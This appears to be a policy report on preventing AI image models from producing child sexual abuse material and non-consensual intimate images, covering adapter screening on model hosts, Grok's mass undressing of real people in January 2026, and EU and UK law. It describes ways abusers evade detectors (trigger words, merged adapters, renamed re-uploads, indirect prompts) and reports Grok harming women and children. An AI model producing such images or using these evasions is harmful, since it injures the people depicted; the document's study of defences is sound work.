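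Part of such a test would be lawful. A tester could fine-tune a model on ordinary pictures of pets or products, as many users will, and then repeat the NCII attacks with photographs of adults who have agreed to take part. They could also train it on lawful adult pornography and measure how much work it takes to undo the safeguards. Testing rival models in the same way would give a much better estimate of marginal risk than comparing unmodified models.

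Black Forest Labs has kept its general approach. On 15 October 2026 it released FLUX 3 Image Klein, an open-weight model with 5.6 billion weights that can run on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026) reports that Cinder evaluated both versions. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), tools for training adapters supported the model from the first day. The company relies largely on moderation by Hugging Face and Civitai to stop people from spreading adapters made for abuse.

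## Screening modified models on hosting platforms

A developer who tests a base model cannot test the adapters that other people later make for it, and often never sees them. The site that hosts an adapter has the file and can check it before anyone downloads it.

### Adapters that depict real people

*Deepfakes on Demand*, a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted the models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total, and 80% of the models were LoRA adapters. The first appeared in November 2022, and users added almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone. Not everyone depicted was famous; one was an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers.

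The researchers also labelled 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and FLUX on both sites, using their names and descriptions. About 2,080 depicted real people (1,884 on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face), and 96% of those versions depicted women.

These counts of files and downloads don't show how many abusive pictures people made. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, and an adapter for an actor's face can also make ordinary portraits. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" but only 77 of them "nude". Civitai's rules at the time may explain why so few were tagged "nude". They banned suggestive pictures of real people but not the adapters that could make them, so an uploader could comply by advertising an adapter with innocent pictures.

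Civitai seems to have enforced its ban on photorealistic depictions of minors much better. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM, and the Oxford researchers found no model designed to depict minors photorealistically. But they judged models by their names and descriptions, so they could have missed a disguised one.

### How the rules changed

Civitai changed its rules on real people in 2025, mainly because of pressure from payment companies. It first stopped users from earning money on such content and made it harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It still lost its card processor and had to stop taking card payments on 23 May, 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported. The day before, Civitai had announced in its *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove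 every model and image based on a real person, including private individuals and innocent pictures. It needed the change to continue talks with specialist payment firms. It also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. In July, a similar site, Tensor.Art, temporarily restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same kind of pressure, 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported.

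A ban on models of all real people is crude because it also removes adapters that people made of themselves. It can block political satire too, since two of the deleted models depicted Vladimir Putin, whom someone might well want to mock. But a host can't tell from a file whether the person depicted consented, and a ban on everyone removes the need to find out.

Many of the banned models soon reappeared elsewhere. In *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinić (2026) studied more than 230,000 Civitai models and found that the site had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. Using their list, 404 Media traced more than 5,000 of these to Hugging Face, where users had uploaded them again under names such as "Test model" (*Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). Hugging Face did not respond to the reporter's questions. The Oxford researchers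 understood its policy to ban any content published without the explicit consent of the people represented, whereas 404 Media found nothing in it that explicitly forbade models of real people.

Hugging Face could have caught many of these copies with hash matching, which works for model files as well as pictures. Civitai already identifies each file by a cryptographic hash, so another host could compare new uploads with a list of deleted files. Thorn reported in 2024 that Civitai kept such a list to stop people from re-uploading models it had removed for child-safety reasons. Hash matching takes little computation and produces almost no false matches, but it misses any file that has been changed, even slightly. In October 2026, Civitai also began refusing files already live on another creator's page, according to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026). Civitai presented this as a rule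 about copying other creators' models, but the same check could work for banned models if hosts shared their lists.

By then Civitai was running two sites, civitai.com and civitai.red. The only account of when they separated comes from a competitor, Sogni, whose *The creator-first Civitai alternative* (2026) says that Civitai moved its full catalogue and its community for sexual content to civitai.red in April 2026, and that civitai.red takes only cryptocurrency. If that is right, card companies have lost much of their influence over the site where it would matter most. In October, Civitai's terms for civitai.com explicitly prohibited sexual content involving minors, in any style. Later that month, its service for training adapters stopped checking the captions on training pictures and now checks only the trigger word, which a user types to activate the adapter. Releasebot's copy of the announcement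 gives no reason for the change. Civitai is unusually well placed to check adapters made with this service, because it handles both the training pictures and the finished adapter.

### Gaussian probing

For most other uploads, a host has only the file and the uploader's description of it. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, collected the public records of 63,288 image adapters from one large platform. Only 21% came with a detailed account of how the adapter was trained, and uploaders can falsify these accounts. In many countries, testers can't lawfully run an adapter they suspect of generating CSAM. They also might not know which prompt to use, because a maker can hide the ability behind an obscure one, as *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) points out.

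In April 2026, a team led by Vinith Suriyakumar of MIT, with researchers from Thorn, published a way to examine an adapter without generating images. The method, called Gaussian probing after the Gaussian distribution of the random noise it uses, has five steps.

1. The software loads the adapter into the base model it modifies.
2. It gives the model random noise, as it would to make an ordinary picture, but no prompt.
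3. Over 30 denoising steps, it records the activations, which are the numbers that the model computes internally, at chosen layers. It never produces a finished picture.
4. It repeats this with many samples of noise and averages the results.
5. A simple classifier, which the researchers have trained on adapters of known types, assigns the average to a category.

For one layer, the average is

$$\hat{\Psi}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t(\Delta, \nu_i)$$

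Here $\Delta$ is the adapter, $\nu_i$ is one of $m$ noise samples, $T$ is the number of denoising steps, and $h_t$ is the list of activations at step $t$. The method works because the noise has no subject, so if two adapters on the same base model start from the same noise and produce different averages, the difference comes from the adapters. An adapter trained on pornography changes the activations somewhat differently from one trained on landscapes, and averaging over many samples makes the difference easier to see.

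The team first tested this on adapters it had trained itself, about 1,000 per class, with one class trained on harmless pictures and the other on lawful adult pornography. The base models were Stable Diffusion 1.5, its larger successor SDXL 1.0, and FLUX.1-dev. The team varied the training settings at random so that the classifier could not rely on them. In the harder version of the test, the classifier had to sort adapters trained on datasets not represented in its own training. Gaussian probing did well, but a simpler method that used a compressed copy of the adapter's weights did better on two of the three base models.

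The simpler method was partly recognising the training dataset. It could tell apart adapters trained on two harmless datasets almost as easily as it could tell a harmless adapter from a pornographic one. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, Gaussian probing could hardly distinguish adapters trained on two datasets of the same kind, which suggests it was detecting the type of content. On SDXL, it seemed to detect both the type of content and the specific dataset.

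The team tested both methods on about 1,000 SDXL adapters from Civitai, roughly half of them pornographic. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen pornographic adapter a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Both methods scored about 0.92. But people who made pornographic adapters tended to use settings that change the model more, and the simpler method was largely measuring the size of that change. After the team rescaled the adapters to remove differences in the size of the change, the simpler method fell to 0.83, while Gaussian probing scored 0.94.

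### What 100 percent accuracy means

The team then tested adapters that people had made specifically to generate CSAM. Authorised organisations held the adapters, and the researchers never handled the abuse images. The classifier had to label each adapter as harmless, adult pornography or CSAM. In a press release reproduced in WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, MIT described the classifier as "100 percent accurate" in identifying the CSAM adapters.

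That figure is the recall, so the classifier found all of them. But it had only 18 adapters to find for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev. If its true recall for Stable Diffusion 1.5 were 85%, it would still find all 18 about 5% of the time, since $0.85^{18} \approx 0.05$. By the same calculation, a true recall of 92% for SDXL or 96% for FLUX.1-dev would be compatible with a perfect score. This assumes that the adapters were a fair and independent sample. If several came from the same maker, or from similar pictures, the test was easier than it looks. For good reasons, the team does not disclose where it got the adapters, so outsiders can't judge whether the sample was fair and independent.

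The press release also omits the false positives. The classifier wrongly labelled as CSAM fewer than 1% of the harmless adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, but 4.21% of those for FLUX.1-dev. It gave the same label to about 2 to 4% of the pornographic adapters. Some of those labels may be correct, because nobody knows whether the adapters' makers included abuse images in the training data.

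The FLUX.1-dev figure is the most worrying for a host, since 69% of the adapters in the survey by Africa and colleagues were for FLUX models. It may improve with more noise samples. The team used only four for this model, because of its size and the security restrictions, compared with 512 for the other two models. The team concludes only that the three kinds of adapter can be separated in this data, which is a much more modest claim than the one in the press release and doesn't establish near-perfect detection on a real platform.

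### Reading the weights alone

In July 2026, Africa and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, published a cheaper method that never runs the model. An adapter stores its change to each layer as two small matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product $\Delta W = BA$ the software adds to the original weights. For an adapter that teaches one subject, this change might look roughly like

$$\Delta W = \gamma\, w a^{\top}$$

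where $a$ is the cue to which the adapter responds, $w$ is the direction in which it pushes the layer's output, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the push. With an adapter for a particular dog, $a$ would correspond to the word that calls up the dog, and $w$ to the dog's appearance. Real adapters are less tidy, but a standard calculation called singular value decomposition splits any matrix into parts of this form and ranks them by strength. The method keeps the output direction of the strongest part, called $u_1$, for each layer it examines, joins these together and gives them to a simple classifier. Making the adapter stronger or weaker changes $\gamma$ but not the direction, so rescaling has no effect.

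Despite the paper's title, the researchers trained only harmless adapters, none of them on CSAM, and tested whether the method could identify what each had learned. The most relevant test used 300 adapters trained on synthetic faces of adults, youths or children. The researchers also ran their own version of Gaussian probing for comparison.

| | Gaussian probing | Weights alone |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model | Yes | No |
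| Apparent age, AUROC | 0.967 | 0.993 |
| Animal genus, AUROC | 0.860 | 0.987 |
| Seven kinds of subject, AUROC | 0.986 | 0.976 |
| CSAM adapters tested | 126, by Suriyakumar's team | None |

The comparison is a little unfair to Gaussian probing, because Africa and colleagues recorded activations at only one layer, while Suriyakumar's team had found that the method needed several. Combining the two methods raised the score for the seven subjects to between 0.993 and 0.995, so the methods seem to make partly different mistakes.

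The age detector still worked well after some simple attempts to disguise an adapter. Adding noise to the weights or storing them less precisely made little difference. When the researchers hid what an adapter had learned behind a trigger word, the detector still identified adapters of children with an AUROC of 0.96. Two other kinds of disguise were moderately effective, and the researchers have withheld the details.

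Adapters made from unfamiliar pictures could be a bigger problem. When Africa and colleagues trained a bird detector on one photo collection and tested it on another, its AUROC was 0.77 or 0.85, depending on which collection it was trained on, compared with 0.957 when it was trained on both. All the adapters in the age test were made from a single collection of faces. The researchers also ran the age detector on 100 adapters of people from outside that test, and it never gave any age group a probability above 70%. Since these people do have ages, the result could mean that the detector works poorly on new faces, although the researchers count it as a success because the adapters had no age label.

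Even with a perfect age detector, a host would also have to detect sexual content to find adapters that produce CSAM, because some adapters that depict children are legitimate. A parent may train one on family photographs, and an illustrator of children's books may need one that draws children. Africa and colleagues have not tested detecting age and sexual content together.

### When harmful uploads are rare

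Suppose people upload 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are harmful. A screen that catches 95% of the harmful adapters and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 95 harmful adapters and 999 harmless ones, so fewer than 9% of its flags would be correct. At the 4.21% false-alarm rate that Suriyakumar's team found for FLUX.1-dev, a screen would flag about 4,200 harmless adapters. Even if it caught all 100 harmful ones, only about 2% of its flags would be correct.

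A screen like this is still useful because it narrows 100,000 files to about 1,100, and a flagged file is roughly 87 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random. But a host shouldn't delete accounts or report people to the police because of a flag alone, since it would accuse about ten innocent people for every guilty one. The host could instead hold each flagged upload until a person has reviewed it, which would only delay innocent uploaders. At ten minutes per file, 1,094 reviews would take about 180 hours.

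A suspected CSAM adapter is harder to review than a flagged picture because the reviewer can't lawfully run it to see what it produces. The reviewer has to rely on the description, the sample pictures, the uploader's other files and, if the host trained the adapter, the training data. Some cases will remain undecided. The host could reasonably refuse to publish those adapters, without accusing the uploader of a crime, and allow an appeal. Civitai already has an appeal form for models it removes.

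A second automatic screen could reduce the reviewers' work. If it kept 90% of the harmful adapters that the first screen had flagged and only 10% of the harmless ones, reviewers would have about 185 files to check, nearly half of them harmful. However, it would miss nine or ten harmful adapters, in addition to the five that the first screen had missed. A host could reduce that loss by also sending reviewers the files that the second screen had cleared, at a lower priority. The weight-only method would be a natural choice for one of the two screens because it takes little enough computation to run on every file, but nobody has yet measured how the two screens perform together on CSAM adapters.

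### What adapter screening misses

Both methods examine one adapter at a time, so they can miss the files Mai and colleagues described, which are harmless alone but abusive together. People also merge adapters into a single file. Africa and colleagues show mathematically that a strong harmless component can then hide a weaker harmful one from their method. Their method could often detect faces that made up only 5 to 10% of an adapter's training pictures, but they did not test merged files in the same way.

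Some people upload a fully fine-tuned model instead of an adapter. Neither method has been shown to work on such a file, which may contain changes to billions of weights. A host that knew the original model could subtract its weights from the new ones and analyse the difference, but that would need its own tests. The weight-only method also hasn't been tested on changes to the text encoder, the part of the model that interprets the prompt. In the survey by Africa and colleagues, about half of the adapters with detailed training records had involved training the text encoder. Suriyakumar's team did include the text encoder in its controlled tests, and this raised recall by 28 percentage points on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

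Hosts can screen only the files uploaded to them, so people can still share abusive adapters in private groups. A stricter host may push more of them into these groups, though it would still deter casual users. Police could also use either method on files from a seized computer without generating any images.

Adapter screening also does not help if the base model can already make the pictures by combining things it learned separately, because an abuser may not need an adapter. Gaussian probing was designed to find what somebody has added to a model, and Suriyakumar's team leaves open whether a similar method could work on the base model itself.

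## Grok in January 2026: a closed image model that failed

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Its image model is hosted, and people use it through X or Grok's app and website, so xAI had the same controls that OpenAI had with DALL-E 2. But for about two weeks around the turn of 2026, Grok turned photographs of real women and children into sexualised images and posted them publicly on X. Whether outsiders can download a model is separate from whether anybody vetted it, but the two are easy to confuse because most of the argument about vetting is about open weights.

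### Undressing on request

X users could ask Grok's account to alter a photograph, and it would post the result publicly. By late December 2025, users were asking it to undress people, according to Dawn's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot is facing widespread backlash on X* (2026). The New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days, and it posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many.

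Many users simply asked Grok to remove a woman's clothes, put her in a bikini or change her pose. Some of the women were actresses or influencers, and others seemed to be ordinary users of X. One of them wrote to Grok on 5 January, "I didn't give you my permission".

### How many images

The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, separately estimated how much of this output was sexualised.

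| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period sampled | 1 to 7 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| Method | Two AI models, with people checking a selection | AI-assisted classification |
| What it counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | 3.0 million of 4.6 million |

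The CCDH's total is higher partly because it also counted men and children and covered two more days. The CCDH called an image sexualised if the person was in a sexual position, wore revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or had fluid on them meant to look sexual. It cautioned that it had not examined the prompts or the original photographs, or determined consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the three million may therefore show invented people, or users who asked for a picture of themselves, as Musk may have done. But neither estimate includes images that people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

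The CCDH found 101 sexualised images in its sample that appeared to show children. Each sampled image represents about 231 on X, so the estimated total is roughly 23,300. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of at least 23,000 CSAM images. That goes beyond the evidence, because 23,000 is a central estimate and some pictures of children in swimwear may not meet a legal definition of CSAM. But the finding that Grok sexualised children doesn't depend on this estimate, because the Internet Watch Foundation reported it separately before the British regulator opened its case, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026).

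For comparison, Conger and colleagues mention Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, which hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison is loose because many of Grok's images showed people in bikinis. But it shows how much faster abuse can grow when a large social network builds an image generator into its service.

### What X changed

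In its first public response, on 3 January, X blamed the users who had written the prompts, threatened them with suspension and legal consequences, and announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). This resembled Khurana's 2022 argument for regulating how open models are used, but it was much less convincing from X, which ran the model itself and published its output.

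On 8 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but anyone willing to pay could still make images that undressed strangers. On 14 January, X said nobody could now ask the account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. X seems to have blocked certain kinds of clothing and left much of the underlying ability in place.

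None of this applied to Grok's own app and website. Futurism reported that on 15 January they were still producing photorealistic nude images of real people, including in the United Kingdom. So the company closed the most public route first, and people could continue the same abuse in private.

Later evidence is mixed but mostly suggests improvement. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* summarises a WIRED investigation in which researchers said new filters appeared to have reduced the undressing of real people. Users of deepfake forums were complaining about the tighter moderation, which is fairly good evidence that it had some effect. But Grok was still hosting sexual deepfakes of famous women, and people got explicit videos of apparently invented women by describing what they wanted indirectly. Reuters also found that Grok made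 sexualised images even when the user said the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The article doesn't date that test, which may predate some of the later changes to Grok.

### Whether anybody had vetted it

xAI has published no account of testing the image editor before release, and Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, was among the systems without a public card in the *Position* audit. Other evidence suggests that any checks were weak. Vergnolle cites reporting on internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. She also examined the three annual risk reports that X had produced under the EU's Digital Services Act, and none of them assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of CSAM on X as a "low risk item".

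xAI may have tested Grok without saying so, known what it would do, and released it anyway. It had promoted a "spicy" mode for its video generator, so at least some of the sexual content was a product decision. Vergnolle thinks the safeguards "were removed, or never built", though part of her evidence is accusations in lawsuits that no court has yet settled. Whether or not xAI knew, no check stopped it from releasing a model that undressed people in images when asked in plain words. A test like Cinder's editing attacks on FLUX.2 would almost certainly have exposed this within an hour.

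### The regulators

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Both restored access within weeks, after X promised more safeguards. Authorities in Britain, India and the United States began investigations in January.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its case against X on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) examines, among other things, whether X adequately assessed the risk of illegal content on its service and took proportionate steps to prevent it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site.

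On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, after X had fixed a problem Ofcom found that let some accounts without age checks see pornography. That problem was unrelated to the reports about Grok. Ofcom was still gathering evidence about illegal content and had not issued even a provisional finding against X. It promised another update by the end of the year.

In February, Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert, so its investigation covers the social network but not the company that made the model. The Online Safety Act, which Ofcom is enforcing, also exempts some chatbots. According to Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, a chatbot is exempt if users can interact only with it and not with each other, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography.

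On 26 January, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok's features in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026), which is close to the question of whether X vetted them. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess any new feature before deployment if it is likely to have a critical effect on certain risks, including the spread of illegal content. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X had no good reason to leave it out of its reports. The Commission had not reached a decision when she wrote on 3 December.

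### Europe's ban on undressing tools

The EU also amended its AI Act to ban AI systems that generate CSAM or non-consensual intimate content. The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools*. The ban has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

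The ban that negotiators agreed in May would forbid companies to put a system on the EU market for the purpose of creating such content, or to market one without reasonable safety measures to prevent it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The second prohibition matters more for a general-purpose product like Grok, which xAI did not build solely to undress people. The European Parliament had wanted to exempt systems with effective safety measures, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Both versions concern a system's safeguards, not whether its weights are public.

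What counts as a reasonable safety measure is less clear for an open-weight model. A filter that the user can delete might not qualify. Safety training like that of FLUX.2 is more likely to qualify, but regulators would have to decide how much fine-tuning it should withstand. The ban also applies to deployers, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for private, non-professional purposes. Prosecutors would have to use other laws against someone who makes these images at home.

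Enforcement may be uneven at first. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban.

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) argues that the ban should also cover the misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" sites that direct visitors to undressing apps. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. Some of those links come from pages where the content may never have existed. The researchers found manipulated images online of eight members, all women. They argue that most of the harm is on small, often offshore sites, where the EU's strongest duties do not apply, and that EU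 law sets no fixed deadline for removing the images. The United States and the United Kingdom now require removal within 48 hours.

### Closed and open failures compared

Because Grok was hosted, X could reduce the abuse within days by changing its own service. Stability AI could not have done that with Stable Diffusion after releasing the weights in August 2022. But hosting protected nobody until X acted. The New York Times estimated that Grok posted an average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day before the first restriction. X could stop Grok from making new images, but it could not recall the ones people had already saved or shared, just as a developer cannot recall released weights. A hosted service with millions of users can produce a great many such images before anyone intervenes.

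Open-weight models tend to fail more slowly and less visibly, because a user has to find the model, install it and then post the pictures somewhere, whereas Grok both generated and published them. The extra steps probably spare some victims, since many people who would type a request on a social network would not set up software. However, Grok's output was unusually easy to count, and nobody can count the images that people make at home, so Grok's enormous totals do not show that closed models cause more abuse overall.

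Supporters of closed models have a strong argument that hosting at least leaves somebody to hold responsible and records to examine. Ofcom used its formal powers to demand information from X, and its chair, Ian Cheshire, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026) hearing in October that X "has changed". He also said that Ofcom had not known what Grok did until it investigated. An open-weight model would have left no central record of requests for Ofcom to demand. Indonesia and Malaysia put pressure on X by blocking the service, but blocking in one country would do little about copies of an open-weight model on people's own computers.

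Accountability has been slow, though. Ofcom and the Commission opened their cases in January, and neither had announced a finding against X over Grok by early December. Individuals have a harder time than regulators. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI over deepfakes of her. According to Futurism, the company countersued, alleging that she had broken its terms of service.

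A regulator could still hold developers of open models, such as Black Forest Labs and Stability AI, to account for what they checked before release. But once people have downloaded the weights, these developers can't make changes to those copies like the ones X made on 8 and 14 January, so they have more reason to test before release.

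## The United Kingdom's law on testing image models for illegal output

Testing an image model for CSAM can itself be a crime, since a successful test creates an illegal image. According to the Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), companies in Britain were either legally blocked from testing whether an AI system could produce CSAM or took a significant legal risk by doing so. They therefore couldn't tell when a safeguard had failed or whether a fix had worked. The memorandum described the same problem for NCII and for extreme pornography, which includes realistic images of life-threatening sexual violence.

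American law bans attempts to generate CSAM, so a company in California risks prosecution if it prompts its own model to produce CSAM, even if the model refuses.

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received Royal Assent on 29 April, creates an offence covering models made to generate CSAM. It also lets the government authorise people to test whether other models can generate such material.

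### The offence of making or having a generator

Making or possessing AI-generated CSAM was already illegal in Britain, but models fine-tuned to produce it were legal. The government's factsheet on the law, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes offenders who train ordinary models on abuse images or on the likeness of a particular child and sell the results. The IWF found one web page with links to models of 128 named abuse victims.

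Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating CSAM, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so the definition covers an adapter as well as a complete model or a website. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Companies can also commit the offence, as can directors who agree to it or knowingly let it happen. Sections 73 and 74 create matching offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland.

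Someone who receives a generator without asking for it has a defence if they don't keep it for an unreasonable time. A person charged with possessing or supplying one can also argue that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was, but this defence isn't open to the person who made it. Other defences protect the intelligence agencies, Ofcom's online safety work, and anyone acting to prevent or investigate crime. The crime-prevention defence applies only to the offence of having or making the generator, so a tester who relied on it would still need protection for the pictures the generator produces.

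A site such as Hugging Face or Civitai does not commit the offence by storing a user's file if it didn't know what the file was when the user uploaded it, and promptly removes it or disables access once it finds out. This is sensible for a site with millions of files, but it gives the host little reason to screen uploads, since a host that never does will seldom know what they are. The rule covers only storage, so if a site trains an adapter for a user, as Civitai's training service does, a prosecutor could argue that the site helped to make it.

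In late August 2026, the official text still marked all three sections as not yet in force. Most of the Act takes effect only when the Secretary of State sets a start date. Until then, police who find a specialised CSAM model on someone's computer but no illegal pictures may struggle to bring a charge.

### Whether the offence covers a general model

The offence depends on whether somebody made or adapted a model "for use" in creating CSAM. A general open-weight model such as FLUX.2 probably falls outside it, because Black Forest Labs made the model for ordinary pictures, even though people can misuse it to create CSAM.

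One reason is that the section on testing separately lists tests of whether technology "may have been made or adapted for use" in creating illegal material and tests of whether it "may be used" to create it. Listing both would have little point if every model that people could misuse counted as made for misuse. The government's factsheet also states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and that it targets offenders who optimise models for abuse.

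Critics of the offence also read it as narrow. In her *Crime and Policing Bill Parliamentary Briefing* (2025), the Children's Commissioner for England asked Parliament to include tools that can create CSAM but aren't optimised for it. Parliament kept the narrower wording. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns for children's safety online, later complained that the offence covered only files "deliberately and exclusively created" for abuse. The offence is narrow, as she said, but the Act doesn't require the purpose to be exclusive, so an adapter made for both CSAM and lawful pornography could still be covered.

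Modified models are harder cases. If someone fine-tunes a model on adult pornography and it becomes popular with people who make CSAM, the uploader can say he made it for lawful pictures, and a prosecutor would need evidence that he intended another use. An adapter that a mother makes to depict her daughter might be almost identical to one that an offender makes to depict the same girl. The legal difference is their purpose, which investigators would have to infer from messages, training pictures or how the maker advertised the file.

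A developer who learned from a test that its general model could produce CSAM, and published it anyway, would probably not commit the offence either, because knowing that others may misuse a model is different from making it for that use.

Parliament wrote the offence for tools that undress adults differently:

| | CSAM generators (section 72) | Generators of fake intimate images (section 99) |
|---|---|---|
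| Acts covered | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying, offering | Making, adapting, supplying, offering |
| Test of purpose | Made or adapted "for use" in creating CSAM, with no further definition | Whether a reasonable person would consider it made or supplied for that use |
| Defence of taking precautions | None | Taking all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent |
| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 3 years |
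| In force | Not by late August 2026 | 29 June 2026 |

The reasonable-person test makes it harder to sell an undressing adapter as a fashion tool. The test probably still doesn't cover a general image model, but a developer who did face a charge would have to prove that it took all reasonable steps. Records of testing before release would help. For an open-weight model, a court would also have to decide whether those steps include making the safeguards resistant to fine-tuning. The EU's ban on undressing tools is unclear on much the same point.

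### How the government can authorise testers

Section 111 of the Act contains the testing defence, and section 112 lists the offences it can apply to. Both have been in force since 29 June 2026, but they only let the Secretary of State make regulations. Testers have no new protection until those regulations exist. By early December, the government did not appear to have made any regulations or authorised anybody.

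The original bill contained a smaller power, limited to testing for CSAM. The government widened it in November 2025 to cover extreme pornography and NCII, as well as text such as advice on grooming children, according to Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*. Lord Hanson was the Home Office minister in charge of the bill in the Lords. The process would work as follows:

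1. The Secretary of State drafts the regulations, consulting the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities about matters within their powers.
2. Both Houses of Parliament approve the draft.
3. The Secretary of State authorises particular testers, and may set conditions and charge fees. Parliament doesn't vote on each authorisation.
4. An authorised tester who follows the rules has a defence to the listed offences, including making and possessing indecent images of children.
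5. The Secretary of State can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The regulations can also make it a crime to break the conditions, punishable by a fine.

The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), named AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) as the kinds of organisation it might authorise to test models. The government can also authorise its own officials, who could include staff at the AI Security Institute. The institute's researchers had only harmless adapters on which to test their method of screening weights.

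The government has not published the conditions. It promised to bring together experts in AI and child safety to work out how to protect sensitive data, prevent illegal images from leaking and look after the researchers who must see them. Hanson told the Lords that testing would have strict mandatory safeguards, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*.

A useful condition would limit how many illegal images a test may create. A tester could stop after, say, three successes, since a model that has complied three times has shown that it can produce CSAM. A safe model would create few such images or none, however long the test ran. The number of attempts still matters. By the formula from Creţu and colleagues, about 300 independent attempts that produce no illegal image would be fairly good evidence that the model complies with fewer than 1% of requests of that kind,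 but would not show that a determined abuser with a new kind of attack would fail.

Authorisation could also fill the largest gap in the vetting of FLUX.2, which is that nobody tested the model after hostile fine-tuning. The listed offences include making a CSAM generator, so the regulations could allow a tester to turn a model into one and measure how much work it takes. Ministers might reasonably refuse to let testers train on real abuse images, since that would use the victims' pictures again. Testers could use lawful pictures instead, but their results might then understate what an offender could do.

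The list does not include the new offence for tools that undress adults. A tester who fine-tunes a model to do that would have to rely on that offence's own defences, such as acting to prevent crime. The Secretary of State can add offences to the list.

The protection also applies only in Britain, so Black Forest Labs might have to send its model to an authorised tester there and keep the illegal output in the country. Its lawyers would still want to know whether asking for the test could be an offence in Germany or the United States, where the company has offices.

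### Permission or duty

The testing defence does not require anyone to apply for authorisation or test a model. A developer that does test can publish the model whatever the result.

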